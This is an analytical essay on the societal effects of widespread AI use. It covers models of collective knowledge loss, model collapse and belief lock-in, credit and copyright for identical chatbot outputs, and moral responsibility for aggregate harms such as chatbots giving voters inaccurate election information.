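Suppose knowledge, $X$, is 4 and $\Sigma^2$ is 0.05. If people's efforts add 1 in each period, knowledge stays at 4. If AI use halves the addition to 0.5, knowledge gradually falls to about 2.9, a loss of more than a quarter, and stays there. It would vanish only if effort kept falling as knowledge fell. That might happen, because specific facts are less useful to someone who lacks the general background.

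Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can disappear completely only if people cut their effort sharply when its benefit falls. In their model, an effort $e$ has a cost of $e^\alpha/\alpha$, and complete disappearance requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1.25. Effort is then roughly proportional to its benefit raised to a power greater than 4 when knowledge is scarce, so halving the benefit would cut effort by more than 15/16. With a reaction this sharp, a sufficiently accurate AI eventually destroys general knowledge whatever the starting point. If people react less sharply, knowledge shrinks but survives.

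Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how strongly people react to AI. Professional standards and curiosity may keep many people learning, and people may spend the time they save on harder problems that produce new general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the assumptions that everyone in a period makes the same choice and that generations don't overlap, since a real community includes older people who can pass on what they know.

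The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already wrong in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's contribution to designing new proteins. In an extension of the model where AI produces some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge can fall but never reaches zero.

One implication is that AI advice can be too accurate for society's good. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a policy of temporarily halting agentic AI and then permanently capping its accuracy. That would mean giving people worse medical and financial advice because of a reaction that nobody has measured. Better ways of sharing what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, raise welfare in the model however strong the reaction is, so they are a much safer choice.

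A related proof in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with everyone using the same system. It compares systems that pool people's knowledge and shows that replacing several specialized systems with one global system worsens learning about at least one aspect of what people want to know. It does not establish whether the global system's advantages elsewhere make up for this.

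### When answers come back as evidence

Some of what chatbots write ends up in the sources that people and models learn from. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the share of opinion pieces an AI detector flagged in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

AI-text detectors miss AI answers that people repeat in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without further help, so the model chose the films even though a person wrote the text. If a chatbot later retrieves the article, it gets its own answer back as if it were independent evidence. Journalists who all relied on the top Google results caused a similar problem, though AI makes such articles much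 cheaper to produce.

#### Training on model output

The best-known research on this kind of loop is about training. Shumailov and colleagues coined the term *model collapse* in 2023 for what happens when each new model learns from text that the previous one wrote. In one experiment, they repeatedly trained a small language model on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

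Models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare ideas first. Suppose 1% of texts mention an idea, and the next model learns from 100 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts mentions it. If the new model's output then replaces all the old data, the idea is lost for good. Later generations lose more ideas in the same way.

The main reply is that developers don't throw the old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the old data, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its original size if the data accumulates. Their experiments with language models had similar results. But keeping the old data doesn't guarantee protection, since Peterson cites other work in which small amounts of AI-made data damaged an image model that then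 recovered poorly.

Even a real case of model collapse would be weak evidence about people. Kallel and El Louadi call the comparison an analogy, because a model in these experiments has to learn from whatever it is given, while people can look for better sources. Human-written text from before 2022 also still exists.

#### How beliefs could get stuck

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a feedback loop between people and a chatbot. *Lock-in* means that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays that way. In the paper's mathematical model, people make their own observations and share their beliefs with a chatbot, which combines them and reports back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the chatbot.

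Suppose a chatbot gives each of $n$ people's beliefs a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. Each time a piece of evidence makes a round trip between the people and the chatbot, its total weight is multiplied by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. With 100 people and weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the multiplier is 2. After ten rounds, one early observation is repeated with about 1,000 times its original weight, and new evidence hardly matters. With both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25, and the weight of the repeated observation shrinks toward zero.

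Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to reach the truth if the multiplier is 1 or less, and certain to miss it otherwise. The proof doesn't establish how far off the group will be, and if the first observations are good, the group could settle very close to the truth. The proof also assumes that people never learn to discount the echo.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on topics such as population decline, and another copy played an expert who learned from them. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But models that imitate people may be much more suggestible than people are.

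The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed the moral, political and religious concepts in messages from WildChat. Over a year, the variety of these concepts fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among people who used GPT-3.5. In both groups, the trend turned downward when a new version of the model arrived. For the most active users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. People's questions can also change for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues seem right to call the evidence preliminary.

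The mathematics shows that a self-reinforcing loss of knowledge is possible and what it depends on. Researchers have observed parts of the loop, such as fewer public questions and more AI text in newspapers, but they haven't observed a whole population's knowledge shrinking because of it.

### Whether the lost claims were worth keeping

The classic defense of hearing unpopular claims is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a rejected opinion may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view. This last argument gives false claims some value only if people argue with them instead of believing them.

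A more recent argument is that groups can miss discoveries when everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one works for 50%. In a trial with ten patients, there is a 17% chance that the new treatment helps fewer than five. If every doctor relies on that one trial, such a result would lead them all to abandon the better treatment, and nobody would then collect the evidence to correct the mistake. If five doctors run separate trials and don't hear about each other's results, the chance that all five abandon it is about 1 in 8,000.

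The philosopher Kevin Zollman used simulated scientists to study this problem in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Groups found the better option more reliably when members shared fewer results or were slow to change their minds. With both at once, they could go on disagreeing for too long, so the useful kind of diversity is temporary. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after an influential study in 1954, but it turned out to be right. In later simulations, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that limiting communication helps mainly when the options are hard to tell apart.

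People also often cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) that a random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. One assumption is that whenever someone is stuck, someone else in the pool can improve on the solution. A large enough random group will include that person, while the "best" group in the proof amounts to copies of a single individual. The theorem therefore shows that extra copies of one problem solver add nothing, not that diversity generally beats ability. That result does apply to people who all consult the same chatbot and add nothing of their own.

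These arguments don't show that more claims are always better. A web search on the causes of autism turns up more distinct claims than a medical textbook does, largely because it includes more false ones. A chatbot that leaves out the false claims improves what its users know, even though they read a narrower range of claims. Wright and colleagues didn't check which claims were true, so we can't tell from their scores whether narrowing removed false claims or true ones.

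Shared facts also help people reason together. Neighbors who disagree about a proposed nuclear plant may never get to the question of whether to build it unless they accept the same figures for its cost and safety. Encyclopedias and national news broadcasts used to supply shared facts, and they drew the same complaint. Peterson notes that critics in the decades after the Second World War feared that a handful of television channels would make everyone think alike.

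The case for variety is stronger for proposals than for settled facts. Landlord reform, pension reform and alternative economic systems are options that people disagree about, not errors, and a chatbot that rarely mentions them makes its users less likely to consider them. To find out how much of the lost variety is of this kind, researchers could collect claims that appear on web pages but not in models' answers, and have specialists separate the mistakes and trivia from the rest.

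## Who can claim credit or originality for a shared output

Leila and Tom, two students who have never met, each have to write a paragraph on why the Roman Republic fell. Both paste the question into the same chatbot, get the same paragraph and hand it in. Neither copied the other, but it would be odd to call either student original.

Two students rarely get identical paragraphs and are much more likely to get the same argument in different words. That raises most of the same doubts about credit but matters less for copyright, which protects the expression of an idea and not the idea itself.

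### Three kinds of originality

A text can be original because the writer didn't copy it, because nothing like it existed before, or because it reflects the writer's own choices. A good novel usually has all three qualities, so people rarely need to separate them.

Whether the students' paragraph counts as original depends on what "original" means. Neither student copied the other, although both copied the model. If the model had never written that paragraph before, it was new to the world when Leila received it but not when Tom received it an hour later, even though he had done exactly what she did. Neither student chose which causes to include or how to describe them.

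Newness is a poor reason to give Leila more credit than Tom. The lack of choices matters more, and would be just as serious if the chatbot had given each student a different paragraph.

Whether Leila and Tom are plagiarists depends on the definition. If plagiarism means passing off another person's words as one's own, it is hard to say whom they plagiarized, unless the model reproduced somebody's text. But both students misled their teachers about who did the work, and Leila would have done so even if Tom had never existed.

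Under American copyright law, a text can be original without being new. Judge Learned Hand (1936) gave a famous example in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, a dispute over whether a film had copied a play. He imagined a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and who, by some magic, composed the same poem. Hand considered the man an author who could stop people from copying his poem, though not from copying Keats's. Patent law, by contrast, requires an invention to be new.

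Hand's imaginary poet chose every word, and the poem matches Keats's by coincidence. Leila's paragraph matches Tom's because both came from the same source, so Leila and Tom are more like two people who copy out the same encyclopedia entry. A common source doesn't always rule out authorship, though. Hand also mentions maps, which inevitably resemble earlier maps of the same place. Two surveyors who chart the same coast share a source, but each does the measuring and drawing, while Leila and Tom did no comparable work.

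A match is also weaker evidence of copying when both works could have drawn on a common source. Hand pointed out that a denial of copying is more plausible if the accused had other material that would have served as well. A case summary from George Washington University's law school describes a dispute over "Perhaps", a song from the 1941 film *Nice Girl*. The court thought that both songs in the case drew on the same public-domain source, which supported its finding for the defendant.

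Suppose a teacher initially thinks there is a 1% chance that one student copied another. If two people working alone would produce the same paragraph once in a billion times, a match makes copying almost certain. But if both used a model that gives two users the same paragraph 1% of the time, the probability of copying is only about 50%:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.50$$

A class of 30 contains 435 pairs of students. If every student used that model, about four pairs would match without anyone having copied a classmate.

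### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that generative AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standards for blame unchanged.

They begin by observing that people can deserve blame for harm they didn't intend, if they were reckless or negligent. If Tom publishes a chatbot's advice on painkillers without checking it and a reader takes a dangerous dose, the fact that the article took him ten seconds doesn't excuse him. This seems right for careless users, but someone who wasn't careless might type a harmless request for a picture and get one full of racist stereotypes. The standard of care could also rise, because people who know that chatbots make mistakes may have a duty to check a chatbot's figures more carefully than their own notes.

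According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, a person has to put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for a good outcome. An editor who instantly and effortlessly picks the best of twenty drafts still deserves credit for the choice, though not for the writing, because good judgment is a talent.

The argument also assumes that people who use generative AI contribute less effort and skill. That is true of Leila and Tom, but much less true of someone who spends a week with a chatbot developing and testing an argument, then rewriting the result. The asymmetry therefore depends on how people use AI, and may be close to zero for some uses.

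If the premises hold for a lot of work, the result is what Porsdam Mann and colleagues call *achievement gaps*, where useful work gets done but nobody can claim much of it as an achievement. People can still be blamed when the work goes wrong.

This happens without AI too. Someone who repeats a good tip from a book gets little credit for it, but can deserve a lot of blame for carelessly repeating a dangerous one. Generative AI makes such cases far more common.

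A better objection is that if careless checking deserves blame, careful checking should deserve credit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want people to vet outputs before using them. When an AI gives a million people the same wrong dose, the user who notices and reports it does something more valuable than writing another article about painkillers. Conscientious users may therefore lose credit for writing but gain some for checking. It is harder to say how much blame each careless user deserves for the combined harm.

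The match between the students' paragraphs doesn't by itself reduce their credit. Two students who independently work out the same proof both deserve full marks. A match is only evidence about how much each student contributed. That evidence is weak when there is one right answer and stronger when there are thousands of acceptable ways to write the paragraph.

Scientific publishing already treats doing the work and taking responsibility for it as separate requirements. A committee of medical journal editors has four criteria for authorship, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a language model could arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and by drafting the paper. But it can't give the kind of approval that commits an author to the published version or be accountable for errors. They would acknowledge a model that made a substantial contribution but not list it as an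 author. They also recommend that researchers disclose how they used a model and attach their prompts and the text it produced, as they did for their own article after using ChatGPT to brainstorm. A reader could also use such an appendix to send the prompts again and see how much of the same text comes back.

### How people judge assisted authors

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Participants rated how much credit or blame a character named Robin deserved for a blog post, on a scale from 0 to 100. Robin produces the post with a standard model such as ChatGPT, with a personalized model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or by hand with information from the internet, then quickly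 skims it and publishes it. The post contains either useful information that helps many people or disinformation that harms them.

The table gives the differences between the average ratings. A dagger marks the statistically significant ones.

| Comparison | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model vs. no AI | −18.5† | −24.7† | −11.8† | no data |
| Credit, personalized vs. standard model | +14.3† | +17.6† | +5.1 | +17.6† |
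| Credit, personalized model vs. no AI | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | no data |
| Blame, standard model vs. no AI | +11.4† | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Blame, personalized vs. standard model | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3† | +3.7 |

The Singapore results are missing because of a programming error. In China, the increase in blame for personalized models was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience with AI and attitudes toward it.

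Using a standard model reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries with data, but it didn't significantly reduce blame in any of them. This fits the proposed asymmetry, except that British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Participants in every country also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. This difference is poor evidence about AI, because it also appeared when Robin didn't use AI. Earp and colleagues warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be directly comparable.

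They conclude that Robin got about as much credit with a personalized model as without AI, because the difference was not significant in any of the three countries. But Robin got less credit with the personalized model in all three. The average difference, weighted toward the more precise estimates, is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 2. Personalization therefore probably recovers much of the lost credit but not all of it.

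One Singaporean participant gave Robin credit because the personalized post was "not statistically derived from the masses". But nobody told participants whether other users had received the same post. In a follow-up study, researchers could tell some participants that a thousand other people had published it too. A personalized model might also copy Robin's tone while making the same points it makes for everyone else, and readers could then credit Robin for the model's ideas.

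The experiment took place in mid-2023, when chatbots were still new to many people, and it used only one kind of blog post. Robin was also careless in every version, so the results don't show how people judge someone who checks the text properly.

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 people about a writer who gets a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel from a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants saw the writer as an author, as a creator and as responsible for the text, but whether the help came from a person or an AI did not. Participants did think it was more important to disclose help from a person than help from an AI.

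Participants gave a human assistant more recognition as an author and creator than an AI that gave the same help. So a writer seems to lose as much credit by relying on an AI as by relying on a person, while the AI gains less than the person would. Some of the credit may go to nobody, as the idea of an achievement gap predicts, though the ratings weren't shares of a fixed total.

These experiments measure people's opinions about who deserves credit, and those opinions can be wrong. The experiments also leave out everyone who contributed before the writer opened the chatbot.

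### Dividing credit among many contributors

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many‑hands problem of generative‑AI outputs*, treat an AI output as the work of a group that can include the user, the model, its developers and the people whose work it learned from. They think it is misleading to look for a single creator. Each member's share depends on several criteria, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. The table applies these criteria to Leila.

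| Criterion | What it measures | Leila's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and non-redundancy | How different the output would be without the contribution | Very low, since Tom got the same paragraph without her |
| Control | How precisely the contributor can steer the output | Low, since she took the first reply |
| Originality | How new and distinctive the contribution is | None, since she pasted in her teacher's question |
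| Time and effort | The contributor's share of the work | A few seconds |
| Leadership | Whether the contributor pursued a specific intention | Low, since any decent paragraph would have done |
| Independence | How far the contributor worked without detailed guidance | Low, since the teacher set the question and the model planned the answer |
| Directness | How directly the contribution shaped this particular output | Some, since her request produced the paragraph |

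Tom's scores are the same. The model contributed more because it selected the causes and the words, but it has no intentions, so it can't show leadership. Its developers contributed to this paragraph only indirectly, by building a system that can write paragraphs, and Khosrowi and colleagues give less weight to indirect contributions.

The writers of the training text are also distant from the result. Removing any one writer's work would probably not change a generic paragraph about Rome. Khosrowi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a copywriter asks ChatGPT for a Mexican restaurant's website text and gets stock phrases about fresh ingredients. Nobody has a strong claim to credit for that text, but it deserves little credit anyway.

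A repeated output can also come mostly from one person. Tim Davis, a computer science professor, complained that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot produced large pieces of his code from a short prompt without naming him. Copilot's chief architect replied that the code was similar but different. On the criteria above, Davis still has a strong claim if the model couldn't have produced the code without learning from his. If a thousand programmers received it, their matching outputs would be a reason to credit Davis, whereas a thousand matching paragraphs about Rome may have no single source.

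Khosrowi and colleagues also consider a student, Julius, who prompts ChatGPT for several passages and combines them into an essay about climate change. They allow that he may be one of the essay's creators but deny that he is its author. An essay's author has to control the argument and understand what it implies, and Julius knows too little about the subject to do so. Leila and Tom did even less than Julius, so by this standard neither of them is an author.

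Users can easily overestimate their own contribution because they don't see what the model would have produced for a different request. Leila may feel that the paragraph is hers, partly because she has never seen Tom's.

It seems odd to give the model the credit that the students don't deserve. Khosrowi and colleagues argue that a friend who sketched some pictures on request would deserve credit, so denying it to a model that made a similar contribution assumes the very point in dispute. But credit also has a purpose among people, because it affects their pay and reputation and encourages them to do more. None of this applies to software. A student can disclose what the model did without treating it as a fellow creator. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that a text with too little human input has no author, which seems a simpler description of the paragraph about Rome.

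Khosrowi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no formula for combining the criteria. It also covers only unedited model output. It can show that a student did very little, but not what percentage of an edited essay belongs to anyone.

### Copyright in the United States

US copyright law requires a human author who created the work independently, with at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that effort alone isn't enough and refused to protect a telephone directory's alphabetical listings.

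Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the requirement that an author be human by applying to register an image made by a machine. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* quotes a description of the image as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". In 2023 a federal court upheld the refusal to register it, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Thaler had named the machine as the author, so the case didn't settle how much a person using AI has to contribute to count as the author.

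The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors, at least with the technology generally available at the time. On this view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the model determines how they are expressed. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes one of the Office's reasons: "identical prompts can generate multiple different outputs".

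Revising a prompt doesn't make the user an author, according to the Copyright Office, which compares it to rolling the dice again. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Office's conclusion that the result "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" and not authorship. According to the law firm Schwabe, some commenters disagreed and argued for "authorship by adoption", in which choosing one output among many shows enough creative judgment. Their argument reasonably supports crediting the user with good taste, but not with authorship, just as choosing a poem for a wedding doesn't make someone the poet.

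Getting the same reply to the same prompt every time doesn't show that a user controls the output, even though the Office treats varying replies as evidence that users lack control. When Horace He got 1,000 identical replies about Feynman, the person asking had no greater claim to be their author. A user controls the output only if it stays the same when the user's choices stay the same and changes when those choices change. If a user keeps rewording a request and still gets a river metaphor, the model determines the metaphor.

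The Copyright Office left open the possibility of a different conclusion if prompts come to control the expression closely, as the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains. The Office's report is guidance, so courts can disagree with it.

A case in California may test who, if anyone, owns a character made with AI. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes the dispute as it stood in August 2026. An Indonesian creator used an image generator to make Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face and a baseball bat, in 15 minutes with seven prompts. The character appears in a popular video game, and the game's maker wants the court to find that nobody owns it. A lawyer on the other side argues that even a drawing that takes 30 seconds can have copyright. That is true, but a person who draws controls every line. The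 number of minutes or prompts matters less than how much of the character's appearance the prompts determined.

### A different answer in China

The Beijing Internet Court accepted prompting as authorship in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger, Liu, published it without permission. The court found that Li's prompts, settings and later adjustments reflected personal aesthetic judgment. It recognized Li's copyright and awarded 500 yuan in damages.

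The US Copyright Office would probably regard much of this process as rerolling the dice. Even the Chinese decision may not help Leila, because it rewards people for making choices through prompts. She made no adjustments and only passed on her teacher's question.

### What a user can own or enforce

Suppose Leila and Tom both publish the paragraph exactly as the chatbot wrote it. In the Copyright Office's view, neither has a copyright in it, so neither can use copyright to stop the other or anyone else from publishing it.

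Even if the law treated Leila as the author, she couldn't stop Tom from using the paragraph. Copyright forbids copying, and he got it from the chatbot without seeing hers. She could in principle stop someone who copied it from her website, but that person could plausibly claim to have got it from the chatbot too, and Leila would struggle to disprove it. A copyright in an output would therefore be worth less if the model repeated that output often.

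The chatbot's provider can't solve this by contract. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 transfer to the user any rights OpenAI has in an output, but if nobody has a copyright in the paragraph, OpenAI has none to transfer. The terms also warn that output "may not be unique" and exclude other users' outputs from the transfer.

Leila has more to protect if she adds something of her own. The Copyright Office accepts that people own human-written material that remains perceptible in an AI output, as well as their own creative changes and arrangements. In Mills's example, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the AI-generated images. If Leila creatively rewrites half of the paragraph, she can stop people from copying her half, but Tom and everybody else can still use the rest.

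A name can be a trademark, which doesn't need a human author because it shows customers who supplies a product. The company representing Tung Tung Sahur's creator has countersued for trademark infringement, though it hasn't tried to register a US copyright. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, told the reporters that people misuse trademark law when they use it to avoid the hard questions in copyright.

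Ordinary shop names, though, fall under trademark law, and a match can be costly. Suppose a chatbot suggests the same name to a thousand people who want to open a bakery. In the US, the first to use a distinctive name in business can generally stop a later bakery from using it where customers would confuse the two. Getting the name independently from the same chatbot is no defense. Anyone who likes a suggested name should check whether someone else is already using it before paying for a sign.

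## Who is morally responsible for the combined effect

In October 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections, an American nonprofit tested how well AI products answer questions about voting. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that 5.9% could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Of the seven products tested, Claude answered one in three voting questions wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. NPR covered the errors the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

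Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection seems to be about a separate test, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, rather than about straightforward questions such as when registration closes.

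If a million voters had asked questions like those in the sample, about 59,000 would have received a misleading answer. The published rates don't show how many would have received the *same* misleading answer, but the errors did cluster by product, with the choice of chatbot mattering more than the choice of question. The test didn't measure how many people missed a deadline because of a misleading answer, so the size of the risk is unknown.

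Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for a wedding speech, and half of them get the same joke about the groom's cooking. Every speech is good, and no guest loses anything as important as a vote. The loss, if there is one, is that wedding speeches in general become less personal and surprising.

The two cases differ in how the harm adds up. A voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong date is harmed even if nobody else got that date, but a wedding speech does harm only if other people give much the same one.

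### What responsibility requires

People are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it, had some control over whether it happened, and could have foreseen it. A county clerk who puts the wrong polling hours on a leaflet meets all three conditions, but a printer who reproduces the leaflet exactly may meet only the first. Blame also requires a fault, such as carelessness. A surgeon can foresee that one patient in a thousand will die in an operation and still do nothing wrong by performing it.

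Whether someone meets the conditions for moral responsibility depends on how we describe the outcome. Anthropic could easily foresee that some share of voters would get wrong dates, but not which voters or which dates. A user, by contrast, can check their own date but can't see what everyone else received.

### If no single use makes a difference

The simplest defense of the wedding speakers is that none of them made a difference. If any one of them had written a different speech, wedding speeches would have been just as similar, so by this argument no speaker is responsible for the loss of variety.

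The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of the harmless torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button once. Each press increases the current reaching a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice, but after all the presses the victims are in agony. Every torturer can truthfully say that nobody would have felt any better without that one press, yet acquitting them all would be absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if by itself it makes nobody noticeably worse off.

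This refutes the general claim that people who make no noticeable difference can't be doing wrong, but it doesn't show that the wedding speakers are. The torturers know about one another and about the agony, whereas a nervous best man doesn't know how many others have his joke. He also has a decent reason to use it.

#### The expected effect

Shelly Kagan offered another reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Many collective harms have thresholds, and a person who doesn't know where the threshold is has some chance of crossing it. Kagan's example is buying chicken from a butcher who orders another 25 birds for every 25 sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of a purchase is one bird.

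Elections have thresholds too. Suppose Dana forwards a chatbot's wrong registration date to a neighbor, who then can't vote. The neighbor has lost a vote whatever anyone else does, so the no-difference defense fails for that harm. It is more plausible as a defense against responsibility for the election result. Suppose the margin is equally likely to take any of 10,000 values, and the neighbor's vote would change the result at exactly one of them. If the result affects 50,000 residents, the expected number of people affected by the lost vote is

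$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 50{,}000 = 5$$

If a thousand people on the neighbor's side lose their votes, the chance of a changed result is 10%, and the expected number of people affected is 5,000, with each lost vote accounting for an equal share. Dana can't treat the effect on the election as zero just because the neighbor's vote probably didn't decide it.

The calculation assumes that all the margins are equally likely. In a 2019 paper on what he calls the inefficacy objection, Mark Budolfson objected that an act's expected effect can be far below the average effect. Real systems often have slack. A butcher who throws away unsold chicken may not order fewer birds when one customer stops buying, and a single vote won't change the result in a seat that one party always wins by 20 points.

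Voting rules can also limit the harm from an error. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. But Michigan lets people register in person through election day, so a voter who missed the earlier deadline could still vote. The same error would do more harm in Texas, where registration closes about a month before the election. Without such details, the average is a poor guide to the expected harm.

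#### When there may be no threshold

Kagan also argued that cases like the harmless torturers must contain hidden thresholds. If a victim reports no pain before the first press and agony after the last, the report must change at some press. Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that the pain itself need not have such a threshold, because "painful" is a vague word, like "heap". Removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap, but it is hard to believe that any single grain made the difference. Wedding speeches could go from fresh to stale in the same way, without any one speech making the difference.

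If Nefsky is right, adding up chances of crossing a threshold can't explain what is wrong in such cases, because there may be no threshold. She later argued (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way. That gives a speaker some reason to leave out the stock joke while it is still unsettled whether wedding speeches will stay varied.

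A more ordinary weakness of the defense, though, is that the best man's choice affects the people in the room, even though it makes no noticeable difference to wedding speeches as a whole. Suppose there are 100 guests, each of whom goes to one other wedding that year. If half of all speeches contain the cooking joke and he uses it too, about 50 of his guests will hear it twice. The harm is still tiny, and they may enjoy the joke both times.

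A user can bear a little responsibility for a combined effect, but users are rarely the main people to blame. In the voting case, most of them stand to lose from it.

### Many contributors, or nobody responsible

Many people and organizations can contribute to a wrong AI answer about voting. A legislature changes a deadline, an election office updates its website, and other sites copy the old or the new date. An AI company trains a model, chooses the sources the model searches, and writes its instructions. Another business may build the model into a product, and a user may pass the answer on.

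Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, when he was writing about government officials. When many people each contribute a part, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the whole. Suppose five parties each handle one step correctly 97% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The final answer is right only if every step is:

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

About 14% of answers are then wrong, although each party has a 97% success rate. I chose the numbers to match the October test, so they aren't evidence of what caused its result. They do show how a poor result can come from work that looks acceptable at each step.

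*AI and Elections* (2026) gives a sense of who contributes to AI answers about elections. States United, a group that works with state election officials, collected 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in early 2026. Of the 3,481 links in them, 41.5% led to state and local governments and 12.3% to Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors have no legal duty to get a filing deadline right. In States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), the head of Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting data to AI companies, calls part of the problem structural because models are trained on old data and look things up only occasionally, so they miss a candidate who filed three days ago.

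With many hands, many people may each be responsible for something. A *responsibility gap* is a more radical possibility, in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary machine can be responsible for what it does because the maker decided how it would behave. But a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold either responsible. The machine can't be responsible either. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that these questions used to be mostly about narrow tasks such as medical diagnosis and driving, and that generative AI extends them to much of everyday life.

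Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson (2015) argued that whether anyone is responsible for a machine depends on the practices people set up around it, and that engineers and companies can accept responsibility for machines they can't fully predict. Daniel Tigard (2021) argued that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines. Similarly, dog owners can be held responsible for a bite they didn't predict, because they decide whether to use a leash.

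The denial that there is a responsibility gap is convincing for the voting errors. People at Anthropic decided that Claude would answer such questions, and with what safeguards, even though no engineer decided that it should give voters in a Michigan district deadlines that were too late. For the wedding speeches, there may be nobody to blame. That needn't be a gap, because a gap requires a wrong that somebody ought to answer for, and it is unclear whether a million pleasant speeches involve one.

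### One disposition, millions of answers

A developer who gives a model a tendency to recommend the same joke affects hundreds of thousands of weddings, whereas a human adviser who recommends it to everyone affects a few dozen. The developer is in effect choosing a rule for what everyone who asks will get, and people judge such rules by their total results.

A developer can't defend itself by saying that its choices make no difference. If it cuts the rate of misleading voting answers from 5.9% to 2.9%, 30,000 fewer people in a million get one, a far larger effect than any single user has.

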